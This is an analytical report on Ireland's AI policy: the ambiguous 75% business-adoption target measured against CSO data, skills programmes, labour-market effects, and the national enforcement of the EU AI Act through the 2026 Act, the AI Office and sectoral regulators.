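The Government's main target for business is 75% by 2030, but the 2023 progress report and the 2024 refresh define the 75% differently. Dara Calleary, the junior minister who signed both forewords, called it "a very ambitious target of 75% of enterprises in Ireland using AI" in the progress report. In the refresh, it became at least 75% take-up of "AI, Cloud, and Data Analytics".

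The second wording could mean that 75% of firms use all three technologies or that 75% use at least one. The EU's Digital Decade programme has its own 75% target for 2030, which counts firms that use any one of the three.

The difference is enormous. In 2025, 20.2% of Irish firms used AI and 73% paid for cloud computing, according to the CSO's *Digital Sustainability and Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, a release from the Central Statistics Office. At least 28% did some form of data analytics. The CSO figures do not show how these groups overlap, but they do set limits:

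| What a firm must use | Share of firms in 2025 | Distance from 75% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 20.2% | 54.8 points |
| AI, cloud and data analytics together | At most 20.2% | At least 54.8 points |
| Any one of the three | At least 73% | At most 2 points |

Under the loosest reading of the target, Ireland had almost reached it five years early, and a firm could count towards it without using any AI. Much of the cloud figure comes from ordinary office technology, with 64% of firms buying cloud email and 58% buying office software. If the Government counted only more specialised cloud services, such as accounting software, the share of firms certain to count would fall to about 53%.

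Of the three versions, only Calleary's measures AI use directly. It shows Ireland far behind, with the widest gap among small firms.

| Firm size | Used AI in 2025 | Points short of 75% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small (10–49 people) | 17.2% | 57.8 |
| Medium (50–249) | 28.6% | 46.4 |
| Large (250 or more) | 57.7% | 17.3 |
| All | 20.2% | 54.8 |

AI use by firms is growing quickly, from 8.1% in 2023 to just over 15% in 2024, according to the CSO's *Information Society Statistics* (2026). It is rising by about six percentage points a year, but meeting the target requires eleven. At the current pace, about half of firms would be using AI in 2030. Adoption could speed up as the tools improve and appear in software that firms already own. But Ireland is only level with the EU average of 20.0%, and even Denmark, the EU leader, had reached 42.0%.

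Small firms are catching up in relative terms. Their rate rose from 12% to 17.2% in a year, while the rate for large firms rose from 51% to 57.7%. But the gap grew slightly, from 39 to about 40 percentage points. A skills report in August 2026 warned that this divide could produce a two-speed economy, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland creating AI jobs at up to three times pace* (2026).

These size classes start at ten people, so the CSO figures leave out the smallest businesses, including many that could claim the €5,000 voucher. The official figure will not change if these businesses start using AI.

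### Why other surveys give higher numbers

Several other surveys found much higher AI use. Amazon Web Services found that 65% of Irish companies used AI in 2026, up from 45% a year earlier and the highest rate in Europe (Kitson, 2026, *Ireland leads Europe in AI adoption*). A survey of 250 organisations for Trinity College Dublin and Microsoft found 92% adoption (Education Awards, *Trinity College Dublin and Microsoft Ireland report widening AI skills gap*). A 2024 OECD survey found that 33% of Irish SMEs used generative AI, the third-highest rate among seven countries (Smyth, 2025, *How AI is transforming the Irish Labour Market*).

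Some of the difference is timing, since the CSO figures are from 2025. The rest probably comes from what the surveys counted and whom they asked. One manager may say that the company uses AI because a few employees draft emails with ChatGPT, while another in the same situation may say that it does not. About a third of Irish workers use AI at work, and almost half of those use it every day, according to The Irish Times' *Engagement with AI at work growing, survey finds* (2026). Amazon and Microsoft also sell AI services, so they have an interest in showing that many businesses already use AI. The CSO's survey is the better guide for judging a national target.

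The surveys agree more closely on how deeply firms use AI. In the Trinity and Microsoft survey, only 10% of leaders described their use of AI as advanced. AI saved at least two hours per employee each week at 54% of large organisations, compared with 25% of SMEs. The Small Firms Association found that fewer than one in five small firms had built AI into their business models, according to The Irish Times' *Fewer than one in five small firms* (2026). Among firms that did not use AI, 31% blamed a lack of technical expertise. CeADAR's courses and trials are meant to solve this problem, so there is a good case for the service even though its reach is small.

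### 528 places and a third of jobs

The State's planning for AI skills began with a June 2022 study by the Expert Group on Future Skills Needs, which advises the Government. Silicon Republic reported that the group concluded everyone would need some knowledge of AI, whether or not they worked in technology, and recommended a free course for the whole population.

Since the Government promised an update in the refresh, the group has published two short papers on AI and the labour market, in November 2025 and August 2026. It had also planned a fuller study of digital skills for early 2026, which seems to be the one The Irish Times covered that September in *Almost 50,000 more digital specialists needed by 2030, agency says* (2026). Ireland had 173,400 information-technology specialists in 2024, according to Smyth, so 50,000 more would be an increase of over a quarter. Some will come from abroad;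 Ireland ranks third in the world for net inflows of LinkedIn members with AI skills.

For workers already in Ireland, the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment relied on three existing programmes. Skillnet Ireland funds training through networks of employers, from one-day introductions to a master's degree in AI. Springboard+ offers free or subsidised college courses, and the Human Capital Initiative pays for extra places and new courses where employers need skills. The refresh lists these AI places under the two college programmes:

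| Programme | Places |
| --- | --- |
| Springboard+ 2023, three courses | 78 |
| Human Capital Initiative, Pillar 1, three courses | 55 |
| Human Capital Initiative, Pillar 3, at Trinity College Dublin, University College Dublin and the University of Limerick | 395 |
| Total | 528 |

Smyth's figures imply that about 2.75 million people were at work in 2024. The Department expected AI to affect a third of employment, which would be more than 900,000 jobs, or over 1,700 for each place.

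This comparison is a little unfair, because the 528 places are for people who want to study AI in depth. An office worker whose job changes may need only a few days' training. Skillnet provides digital courses for more than 13,400 workers a year, which is closer to the scale required, although many of those courses are not about AI. Even if all of them were, Skillnet would take nearly 70 years to reach 900,000 people. Most of the training will have to come from employers, but a 2026 survey by the research centre Learnovate found that almost half of Irish organisations are failing to tackle their skills gaps (Kennedy, *Irish firms fail to tackle AI skills gaps*).

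The Department's "about a third" may also be too low. It cited a 2024 government study, *Artificial Intelligence: Friend or Foe*, which Smyth cites for a figure of 63% of jobs exposed to AI. AI would mostly help people do their work in jobs covering 33% of employment, and might replace them in jobs covering the other 30%. The Department's figure therefore seems to include only one of these two groups. The business group Ibec's *Ireland risks failing to capitalise on multi-billion euro AI opportunity* (2026) puts the share of roles that will need significant reskilling at 64%. Ibec represents employers, who would benefit from publicly funded training, but its figure is close to the Government's own 63%.

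Money may not be the main obstacle to preparing workers for AI. The State has already set aside €2 billion that it could spend on this, according to The Irish Times' *Government hides behind ‘fiscal rules’ in holding back AI skills investment* (2026). In the headline, the newspaper accuses ministers of using budget rules as an excuse not to spend it.

Schools will take longer to affect the workforce. In the refresh, the Department of Education agreed to write AI guidelines for teachers and school leaders, building on the European Commission's, and to consider where AI belongs in the curriculum. The 2030 strategy adds AI toolkits and training for teachers. These should help with more than programming, since the Government also expects AI to make skills such as empathy and clear thinking more valuable.

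### Evidence on Irish jobs

In November 2025, the Expert Group reported that AI jobs had doubled since 2023, measured by the share of advertisements on the jobs site Indeed that mentioned AI. The enterprise minister, Peter Burke, took this as a sign that "our policies are working", according to the Department of Enterprise's *Ireland’s AI job market doubles in two years, signalling strong economic momentum* (2025). The evidence does not support that conclusion. An employer who adds "experience with AI tools" to an advertisement for an accountant raises the share without creating a job. The share also rose in other countries, and Smyth partly explains Ireland's steeper rise by its large technology, financial and pharmaceutical sectors, which long predate the strategy.

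The group's August 2026 paper ranked Ireland second in the EU for how widely the economy uses AI, according to the Department of Enterprise's *Ireland’s labour market emerges as a global front runner*. That is hard to reconcile with the CSO's finding that Irish firms are only average in their use of AI, unless the ranking depends mostly on individual workers or a few very large employers.

Research by the Department of Finance in February 2026 found that employment in technology among people aged 15 to 29 had fallen by 20%, according to The Sun Daily's *AI adoption already hitting Irish graduate jobs, finance department says* (2026). Officials thought AI's effects were most visible among recent graduates, and that its use might still be concentrated in large multinational technology firms, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland and younger workers ‘most exposed’ to AI impact on jobs* (2026).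 If they are right, the effects could spread as other sectors use AI more.

AI may not be the only cause. Technology companies hired heavily around the pandemic, and some of the fall may be a correction. If AI is taking over junior tasks, young workers should be affected more than experienced colleagues, but the newest evidence on this is mixed. The Irish Times' *Public and private sector action required to deal with AI impact* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that a conference on the future of work was told young and mature workers had been hit about equally. One speaker was from Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions across Europe, so the data may not be Irish. This is a reason to be cautious about the Department of Finance's explanation, but not enough to reject it.

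In 2024, Irish SMEs told the OECD that generative AI had hardly affected how many staff they needed. The Economic and Social Research Institute, an independent Irish body, still regards the overall effect as highly uncertain. ThinkBusiness' *Will AI use in Irish firms lead to job losses* describes how the institute modelled the consequences for the public finances. If few people lose their jobs, or those who do find new ones quickly, higher productivity could raise tax revenue. If many people lose their jobs, income tax revenue would fall and welfare spending would rise. The State would then have less money for retraining when more people needed it, which is an argument for expanding courses early.

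### The business measures to 2030

To address the uneven spread of AI, the 2030 strategy plans a sectoral adoption strategy that will set a target for each key industry. Enterprise Ireland will write an AI roadmap for its client companies, and "AI Sector Champions" will promote the technology within industries, according to gov.ie's *Grow*. The 2030 strategy also keeps the refresh's awareness campaign for SMEs. The Department of the Taoiseach's *Empower* (2026) promises a technology skills roadmap, an observatory to track skills shortages and a single online platform for AI training. The platform could help the furniture maker's staff, who would currently have to work out for themselves whether to try Skillnet, Springboard+ or CeADAR.

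Work on some of these measures had started by December 2026. The hubs had secured their new funding, and the Department of Enterprise had begun consulting three industries for the sectoral strategy, which was due that year. Progress on the Enterprise Ireland roadmap, the sector champions and the training platform is unclear.

The Government also plans an Observatory for Business AI Readiness (OBAIR) to collect newer and more detailed data on how firms use AI. The Department of the Taoiseach argued that existing statistics arrive too late for such a fast-changing technology. OBAIR could also define what counts as using AI, ideally before ministers set the sectoral targets. Otherwise, an industry that had only bought a few chatbot subscriptions could meet its target, while an industry that had rebuilt its production around AI could miss a stricter one.

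## How Ireland enforces the EU AI Act

The governance strand of the 2021 strategy covered the rules that firms must follow when they adopt AI. To give firms practical help, the strategy promised to produce a roadmap for AI standards and to look at regulatory sandboxes.

The National Standards Authority of Ireland, the State body that helps write European and international standards, published the roadmap in 2023. Standards matter because the EU AI Act often sets only general requirements, such as suitable human oversight and well-managed data for high-risk systems, and leaves the technical detail to European standards bodies. The law presumes that a company following the official standard has met the requirement. This should help small firms in particular, since the makers of most high-risk systems check their own compliance before selling them. It is unclear how much of the roadmap the State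 has implemented.

Work on the sandbox, whose first phase was due in 2026, has moved slowly. The AI Office of Ireland is now responsible for setting it up under section 46 of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (the 2026 Act). Firms would have a limited time in the sandbox and in some cases could reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose, with the Data Protection Commission involved.

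The Government's outline of the law would have let the Office give small firms priority access to the sandbox. The parliamentary researchers Lynch and Davis (2026) point out in *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* that Section 46 leaves this out, although EU law requires it. The EU rule still applies in Ireland, but a small firm would have to know about it to use it. The EU's original deadline for every member state to have a working sandbox was 2 August 2026. Lynch and Davis's timeline gives a later deadline of December 2027, though they still use the old date elsewhere. Ireland's sandbox does not appear to have opened.

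### From a list of regulators to an Act

The EU gave member states until November 2024 to name the public bodies that protect fundamental rights. Ireland named nine: the Data Protection Commission, the Environmental Protection Agency, the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission, the electoral commission, the media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, and the four ombudsmen for public services, children, the defence forces, and financial services and pensions. The nine bodies can demand documents about high-risk systems. If the documents are not enough to establish whether someone's rights were breached, the bodies can ask a market surveillance authority to test the system. Market surveillance authorities are regulators that can investigate AI systems and act against breaches of the Act.

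In March 2025 the Government chose a distributed model, in which existing regulators enforce the Act in their own sectors and a central body coordinates them. The Government began with eight regulators and announced 15 competent authorities that September (Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, *Ireland leads the way in EU AI regulation*, 2025). Most are market surveillance authorities, but a few are notifying authorities, which oversee the independent bodies that check some high-risk systems before sale.

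The announcement made the system sound more complete than it was, because the minister's regulations of July 2025 covered only ten of the 15 bodies. The other five were Coimisiún na Meán, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, the Health Service Executive (HSE), the National Transport Authority and the Workplace Relations Commission. The Government had agreed to designate them, but the amending regulations took effect only on 31 July 2026. Ireland was still ahead of most of the EU. According to Euronews (2025), only seven of the 27 countries had set up a single point of contact for the Act by September 2025.

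The Government published its outline bill on 4 February 2026, and an Oireachtas committee held four days of hearings. Ministers approved the full Bill on 17 June. The Dáil, the lower house, first debated it on 24 June and finished with it on 30 June, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Keeping Pace with the AI Act* (2026). President Catherine Connolly signed it on 21 July, and almost all of it came into operation on 31 July.

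Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026) notes that no amendments passed. TDs had five days to read the Bill's 139 sections between its publication on 19 June and the first debate. The committee had not yet reported on its hearings, and Lynch and Davis could find no published analysis of the Bill's impact. The Government hurried because much of the EU AI Act would apply from 2 August. The speed did less harm than it might have, because the Bill put no new duties on companies. But it created new criminal offences and powers of search, which parliament would normally examine for longer.

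### From complaint to fine

An investigation can start with a complaint, an inspection or a company's own report of a serious incident. The authority's officers may enter and search business premises, take records and buy a product under a false identity. To enter a home, they need the occupier's consent or a warrant. They can also ask for a high-risk system's technical documents and training data, and in some circumstances its source code. They will often need this material because it is hard to tell from the outside why an AI system turned someone down.

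An officer who reasonably suspects a breach of certain duties, mainly those on high-risk systems and transparency, can issue a contravention notice. This sets out what the company must fix, and the company has 14 working days to appeal to the District Court. If someone has used AI for a banned purpose, or a product threatens people's health, safety or rights, the officer can issue a prohibition notice. The company may then have to restrict, withdraw, recall or destroy the product. The notice can take effect immediately, and an appeal suspends it only if the court agrees. Officers can also seize and destroy dangerous products, or order a company to take down online content if nothing else would remove a serious risk.

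Fines take longer:

1. The officer sends the company a notice of suspected non-compliance, and the company can respond.
2. If the officer still suspects a breach, the authority can refer the case to an independent adjudicator, whom the AI Office assigns.
3. The adjudicator considers written arguments, holds a hearing if the facts are still in dispute, and decides on the balance of probabilities. If there was a breach, the adjudicator sets the fine.
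4. The authority has 14 working days to adopt the finding, or to drop the case if it is not satisfied that there was a breach.
5. The company has 28 working days to appeal to the High Court. If it does not, the authority must ask the court to confirm the decision.

The fine takes effect only when the High Court confirms it. This protects companies from a regulator that acts as both prosecutor and judge, but a well-funded company could probably drag a case out. The maximum fines come from the EU AI Act:

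| Breach | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- |
| Using AI for a banned purpose | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Breaking most other duties | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving regulators false or incomplete information | €7.5 million or 1% |

The limit is the higher of the two amounts for a large company and the lower for an SME. A company with a turnover of €1 billion could pay up to €70 million for a banned use of AI, while an SME with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €700,000. The 2026 Act limits fines on public bodies to €1 million. A larger fine would mostly transfer money from one part of the state to another, but a €1 million fine would do little to deter a body the size of the HSE.

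Authorities can also prosecute. Someone who obstructs an officer or lies to an adjudicator faces a fine of up to €250,000, up to five years in prison, or both. The penalty for ignoring a prohibition notice is much lighter: a fine of up to €5,000, up to six months in prison, or both. A large company could easily afford that fine, though it would still risk a much bigger one for the original breach. Directors and managers can be personally liable if they agreed to an offence or wilfully neglected to prevent it.

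The Central Bank uses its own procedure instead of this one, and the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission gets a new one under the 2026 Act. Coimisiún na Meán and the Data Protection Commission cannot use this procedure yet, because the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (Commencement) Order 2026* (2026) leaves out the two lines of the Act that give them access to the adjudicators. The Department gives no reason for this in its notice. The Data Protection Commission is the authority for high-risk AI in policing, border control and the courts, so it would probably supervise the facial recognition that the AI Advisory Council warned about.

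### What the authorities can enforce now

On 27 July 2026 an EU amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the high-risk rules. They had been due to apply from 2 August, two days after the 2026 Act came into operation. The dates below are from Lynch and Davis and from McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up* (2026).

| Rules | Apply from |
| --- | --- |
| Original bans, such as social scoring and reading workers' emotions | 2 February 2025 |
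| Most transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Duty to mark AI-generated content, for systems already on the market in August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems that stand alone, such as recruitment software | 2 December 2027 |
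| High-risk AI inside products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Stand-alone systems get 16 extra months to comply with the high-risk rules. The European Commission proposed the delay as part of a drive to simplify EU rules and make businesses more competitive. There was also a practical case for it, because the European standards were late and many national authorities were not ready. The delay gives Ireland time to train inspectors and fix gaps in the law. But the high-risk rules will not protect someone who is turned down for a job by a badly designed system in early 2027. Equality and data protection laws will still apply, but they mostly help after the harm has happened, whereas the high-risk rules should make companies test their systems beforehand.

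The European Commission, not Ireland, supervises general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. This includes models from companies with their European headquarters in Dublin.

### A credit score and a job application

The Irish Statute Book's *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) Regulations 2025* (2025) makes the Central Bank the authority for Article 74(6) of the EU AI Act, which covers high-risk AI that regulated financial firms use in direct connection with their financial services. This includes a bank's use of AI to score loan applicants, because the score is part of the decision to lend. The Central Bank can impose the EU AI Act's fines as well as its own existing sanctions. A customer seeking a remedy could complain to the Financial Services and Pensions Ombudsman. William Fry's *Ireland Designates Nine Authorities to Safeguard Fundamental Rights* predicted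 that the Ombudsman would look at credit scoring too.

If the same bank uses AI to shortlist job applicants, the case goes to the Workplace Relations Commission (WRC) rather than the Central Bank, because hiring is not a financial service. The WRC already hears disputes between workers and employers. The bank has its own duties even if it bought the software from someone else.

The Workplace Relations Commission's *WRC Role under EU AI Act* describes two options for an applicant who suspects unfair treatment. The applicant can complain under the EU AI Act through a form on the AI Office's website. This may lead the regulator to examine the system, but the applicant will not get compensation. To seek compensation, the applicant would have to bring a separate case, such as a discrimination case, under the laws the WRC already enforces. Many people will probably want to do both, and it would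 help to explain both options on the form.

The Workplace Relations Commission also expects further legislation to give it powers of supervision and enforcement under the EU AI Act, although the 2026 Act already lists it among the authorities that can refer cases to an adjudicator. The ban on using AI to read workers' emotions has applied since February 2025. Workers can already complain if their employer breaks the ban, but the authority responsible apparently still lacks the powers to do much about such complaints.

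### The AI Office of Ireland

The AI Office, legally named Oifig IS na hÉireann, was established on 31 July 2026. It helps the other authorities apply the EU AI Act consistently, share information and find technical experts. It is also the single point of contact for the public and the European Commission. It must keep a register of banned uses of AI, serious incidents and high-risk systems in critical infrastructure such as the electricity supply. The office also promotes AI innovation, so it has a problem similar to the AI Ambassador's, because it encourages a technology that it also helps to police.

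The AI Office of Ireland's first chief executive, Paul Byrne, came from the Medical Council, where he was executive director of education, innovation and AI. He had earlier worked for the regulators of utilities and of health and social care professionals, according to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026). That experience should help him in an office that has to persuade other regulators to work together.

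Mary Doyle, a former deputy secretary general in the civil service, chairs the seven-member board. It also includes the two former members of the AI Advisory Council, an accountant, and AI executives from a financial services company and a digital media company. The remaining member, Michelle Kearney, led the work to set up the Office and still works for the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, according to the department's *Minister Burke approves appointment of members to Oifig IS na hÉireann Board*.

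The *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* makes the Office independent, but the minister appoints its board, funds it and can order it to follow government policy on AI. Such an order must go before parliament and cannot concern fines or the Office's coordination of regulators. The minister therefore has more influence over how the Office promotes AI than over how it helps enforce the law.

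It is less clear whether the Office is itself a market surveillance authority. The outline bill would have made it one, but the Bill did not. William Fry's *Irish AI Office Loses Market Surveillance Role* (2026) pointed out that Article 70(2) of the EU AI Act requires the single point of contact to be a market surveillance authority. Parliament passed the Bill without fixing this conflict. After the Bill became law, Matheson understood that ministers intended to restore the role through a statutory instrument, which a minister can make without a new Act.

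The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026) is the one instrument that might have designated the AI Office. It names "further bodies" as market surveillance authorities, including the Workplace Relations Commission and probably the other four regulators that had been waiting for designation since 2025. It is unclear from the Department's summary whether the AI Office is among them. If it is not, Ireland is breaking Article 70(2). The practical effect would be small, because even the outline bill gave the Office no sector to supervise, but the breach would be awkward for a body meant to get everyone else to follow the Act.

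The Government promised a second bill for autumn 2026 to cover the EU's amendments and other requirements that the first one left out. This may be the legislation the Workplace Relations Commission is waiting for. It is unclear whether ministers had published the bill by early December.

### Fifteen authorities or one?

Ireland's Department of Enterprise argued that new duties should go to bodies that already understand the sectors involved. The Central Bank knows how banks make lending decisions, and the Health Products Regulatory Authority knows how to judge whether a medical device is safe. Both also have existing powers and working relationships with the companies they regulate. A new agency would have to build all of this while competing for the same few AI specialists. Spain, by contrast, set up a dedicated AI agency, which is both a market surveillance authority and the country's single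 point of contact.

Forvis Mazars' *Who is going to regulate AI in Ireland?* warned that one organisation could face scrutiny from several bodies. The bank in the example above would deal with the Central Bank about its loans, the Workplace Relations Commission about its hiring, and perhaps the Data Protection Commission about both. The 2026 Act allows for cooperation agreements, joint investigations and a forum where the authorities can meet. A single agency would not remove the overlap, because the EU AI Act normally makes the financial supervisor responsible for AI in banks, and data protection law would apply whichever model Ireland chose.

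Funding is a bigger worry, because the Government dropped a levy from the final Bill that the outline bill had included to pay for the work. William Fry expected this to raise questions about resources. The Central Bank is far larger than the Commission for Railway Regulation, but both need people who can examine an AI system. The AI Office can share experts with smaller regulators for the few cases they get each year, but only if its own technical team is large and strong enough. This will probably determine how well the distributed model works. Without that support, how well the law protects people could depend on the sector in which the AI is used.

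It could also be unclear which regulator should act. The AI Office can bring regulators together when a case crosses sectors, but the functions listed in the 2026 Act do not include overruling them, so two authorities could each wait for the other. They could also punish similar breaches differently, because there are three separate procedures for fines. The HSE's position is especially awkward because it runs public healthcare and is also a market surveillance authority. Depending on how the Government has defined its remit, the HSE may have to investigate itself when a patient complains about AI in a public hospital.
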